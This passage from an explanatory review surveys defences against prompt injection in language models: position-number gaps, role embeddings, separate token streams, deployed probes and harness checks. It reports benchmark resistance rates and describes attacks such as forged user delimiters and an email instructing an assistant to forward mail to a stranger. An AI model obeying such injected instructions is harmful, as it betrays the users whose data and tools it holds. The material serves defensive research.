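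The new model used another shortcut, treating the text nearest the start as the system's instruction. In one test, it resisted every attack when the system message began with its main task, but fewer than half when general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came first. Resistance also fell when the researchers moved the task further from the start by changing only its position numbers, so the meaning of the extra sentences wasn't the only cause.

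The researchers suggest that during pretraining, models become good at recognising the start of a text but see far fewer chat delimiters. More varied examples also reduced this shortcut, but this kind of training can correct each shortcut only after someone finds it.

### Widening the gap between positions

Their alternative was to change the position numbers that tell a model where each token is. The method leaves the system message as it is and adds a fixed number, d, to every position from the start of the user message onwards. With d = 512, a short conversation from their paper would have these positions:

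| Part of the input | Usual positions | With the gap |
|---|---|---|
| start of text, and the system role header | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| "Extract verbs from input" | 4–7 | 4–7 |
| end-of-turn token | 8 | 8 |
| user role header | 9–11 | 521–523 |
| "Translate" | 12 | 524 |

The gap puts "Translate" 517 positions after "input" instead of the usual 5. Distances within each message stay the same, so the model can still follow the word order. An attacker who writes the user message can forge a header but can't change its position numbers.

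The table shows how often models resisted attacks after training on the first set of harmless examples. "Tuned markers" means the researchers also trained the vectors of the tokens around the role name.

| Attack | Llama: normal | Llama: tuned markers | Llama: gap | Gemma: normal | Gemma: tuned markers | Gemma: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 93% | 85% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
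| Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 89% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TensorTrust extraction | 33% | 35% | 62% | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 33% | 32% | 37% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helped most against the extraction attacks but lowered resistance in one case. Making the markers more distinctive had little effect. On ordinary requests, Llama's accuracy was 96% to 97% with the gap and 98% without it. With the gap, Gemma still failed against half of the hijacking attacks, and Llama against nearly two-thirds.

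These tests had one system message and one user message. An agent's conversation changes roles many times, and adding a gap at every change could use up a large part of the positions a model can handle. For example, gaps of 512 before and after each of 100 tool results would use 102,400 positions.

### Adding a role signal to every token

StruQ tries to separate commands from data, the way databases are protected, but its delimiters are still in the same token sequence as the data. Marking each token's role in its vector comes closer to a separate channel.

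*Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds a learned vector for the role to the vector for the token:

x_t = E[w_t] + S[h_t]

Here w_t is the token at position t, E[w_t] is its usual vector, h_t is its level in the hierarchy and S[h_t] is the vector for that level. The method has four levels, and the model learns their vectors during supervised fine-tuning. The word "delete" therefore enters the network with one vector in a system message and another in a tool result. According to Edelman and colleagues, Panickssery and Ackerman (2025) also propose adding role vectors.

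*ASIDE* (Zverev and colleagues, 2025) has only two categories, instructions and data. It leaves the vectors of instruction tokens unchanged and rotates those of data tokens:

x_t = E[w_t] for an instruction, and x_t = R E[w_t] for data

R is a fixed orthogonal matrix, so it preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. For example, a quarter turn in two dimensions changes (3, 4) into (−4, 3), which also has length 5 but points in a different direction. The data tokens therefore keep the same relations to one another, and the model can use each token's vector to distinguish data from other tokens.

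Four role vectors of 4,096 numbers each add only 16,384 parameters to a model that may have billions, and *ASIDE*'s rotation adds none because it isn't learned. The harder part is changing the training and the serving software, which has to pass each token's role to the model along with its ID. An interface that accepts only a single string can't pass roles separately.

A model may not use a role signal even if an attacker can't forge it. In ordinary training data, the signal agrees with the markers and the style of the text, so training does not particularly favor relying on it over them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues suggest using their harmless training examples to check whether role vectors improve a model's ability to tell who is speaking.

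### Separate streams for separate roles

A more radical change is to give each role its own stream of tokens, as Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) did in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, instead of putting the whole conversation into one sequence. At each step, the model reads one token from every input stream and writes one to every output stream, using a blank where it has nothing to write. This lets it think or answer while the user is still typing.

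The model can use tokens from any stream, but only from earlier steps. Each token also carries a learned vector for its stream:

x_(h,t) = E[w_(h,t)] + e_h

Here h is the stream and t is the step. This resembles the role vectors above, but each stream also has its own position numbers, starting from zero. The streams don't need delimiters to show who is speaking. If the model wrote "Yes, please deploy" in its output stream, the words would not appear in the user's stream unless the software copied them there.

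For the security tests, the researchers trained two base models on the same conversations, either in separate streams or joined into one, with no examples of attacks. They put the attacks in the user stream and counted an attack as successful if the answer violated the system message.

| Attack success rate | Qwen2.5-7B: one stream | Qwen2.5-7B: separate streams | Qwen3-4B: one stream | Qwen3-4B: separate streams |
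|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust, direct attacks | 75.6% | 54.8% | 74.6% | 47.1% |
| Gandalf, direct attacks | 97.6% | 96.2% | 98.8% | 95.7% |
| StruQ, indirect attacks | 76.0% | 42.2% | 80.7% | 41.9% |

Separate streams lowered the success rate of the indirect attacks by more than 33 percentage points on both models. They made little difference on Gandalf, where an attacker can keep trying to extract one secret. A success rate of about 42% is still far too high for an agent with access to private data, though these models had no training against attacks. The design changes the token vectors, the positions and the attention pattern together, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

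The separation didn't make the models less capable overall. Instruction-following scores stayed about level on Qwen2.5-7B and rose by 8 to 10 points on Qwen3-4B. In separate efficiency tests on Qwen3-4B, accuracy on the MATH500 math problems rose from 60.8% to 64.0%, and the delay fell by about 42%. However, the models were small, and the researchers trained them on very little data by current standards. A developer would also need new training conversations, because nearly all existing ones consist of sequential messages.

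### Probes in a deployed model

Detection is easier to add to an existing model because it doesn't require a new input format. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in its 2026 description of Claude Opus 5 that it uses linear probes to detect and flag injected instructions. This applies methods from research on activations to a model that the public uses.

Because these probes detect instructions rather than impersonation, they could in principle catch some attacks that Edelman and colleagues' detector would miss. They might be more likely to wrongly flag harmless text that contains instructions, such as a recipe or a software manual.

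The probes might help explain why Anthropic reported much lower attack success rates for Opus 5 than Edelman and colleagues did, but so might Anthropic's other safeguards. A fair test would run the same attacks with the probes on and off, and include enough harmless tool results to measure false alarms.

### Forged delimiters and adaptive attackers

Edelman and colleagues write that the studies of role vectors, position gaps and separate streams report better resistance to prompt injection. They object that these studies didn't test injections with forged special tokens, the attack these designs seem most suited to stop.

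The designs might well resist such attacks, because a forged user header in a tool result would still carry the tool's vector or remain in the tool's stream. But this is a prediction, and training against one kind of attack has transferred poorly to another. Edelman and colleagues' AgentDojo test could settle this by showing whether the new signal makes a model treat forged user messages differently from genuine ones.

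The objection applies less to training on delimiters. StruQ and SecAlign were both tested against attacks with imitated delimiters, although these imitated a single instruction and answer, not a long conversation with tools. Guo and colleagues found that IH-Challenge made GPT-5-Mini more robust to fake system messages that were absent from training. In Edelman and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 followed forged users almost as often as genuine ones. This doesn't contradict the GPT-5-Mini result, because the models differ, but it does show that fake system messages and fake users are worth testing separately.

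A defence can also do well against a fixed set of attacks but fail when attackers adapt to it. Zhan and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have frequently broken recent defences. IH-Challenge is better tested against such attacks than most defences are, because both people and an attacking model could revise their attempts. People succeeded less often against the trained model, but the attacking model's success rate rose steadily as it learned. It rose more slowly when a monitor checked the answers.

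### Leaving the burden to the surrounding system

Some security researchers conclude that a model's ability to tell roles apart shouldn't be the main protection. Rehberger, whom Willison quotes, advises against relying on system instructions alone to protect data or control sensitive tools. Wallace and colleagues also describe their training as one layer of protection among several, and suggest asking users to approve certain actions.

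An email assistant might read a message telling it to forward the user's mail to a stranger. The harness could check its own records, as the web fetch tool in Claude Managed Agents does, and forward mail only to addresses the user has typed. The attack would then fail even if the model wrongly attributed the request to the user. A stricter system could keep untrusted text from influencing which tools run.

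This protection has its own drawbacks. The rule would stop a user from forwarding a message to an address listed in a document, unless the harness asked for approval. It also restricts only the model's actions, not its text, so an injected instruction could still distort a summary. It works only if the harness has recorded each message under the right role.

Training a model to respect roles remains useful where a fixed rule would block too much or can't be used to judge the answer. But attackers still succeeded on 11.7% of tasks against OpenAI's trained model, which is a strong reason to put an independent check on actions such as sending money or deleting files.
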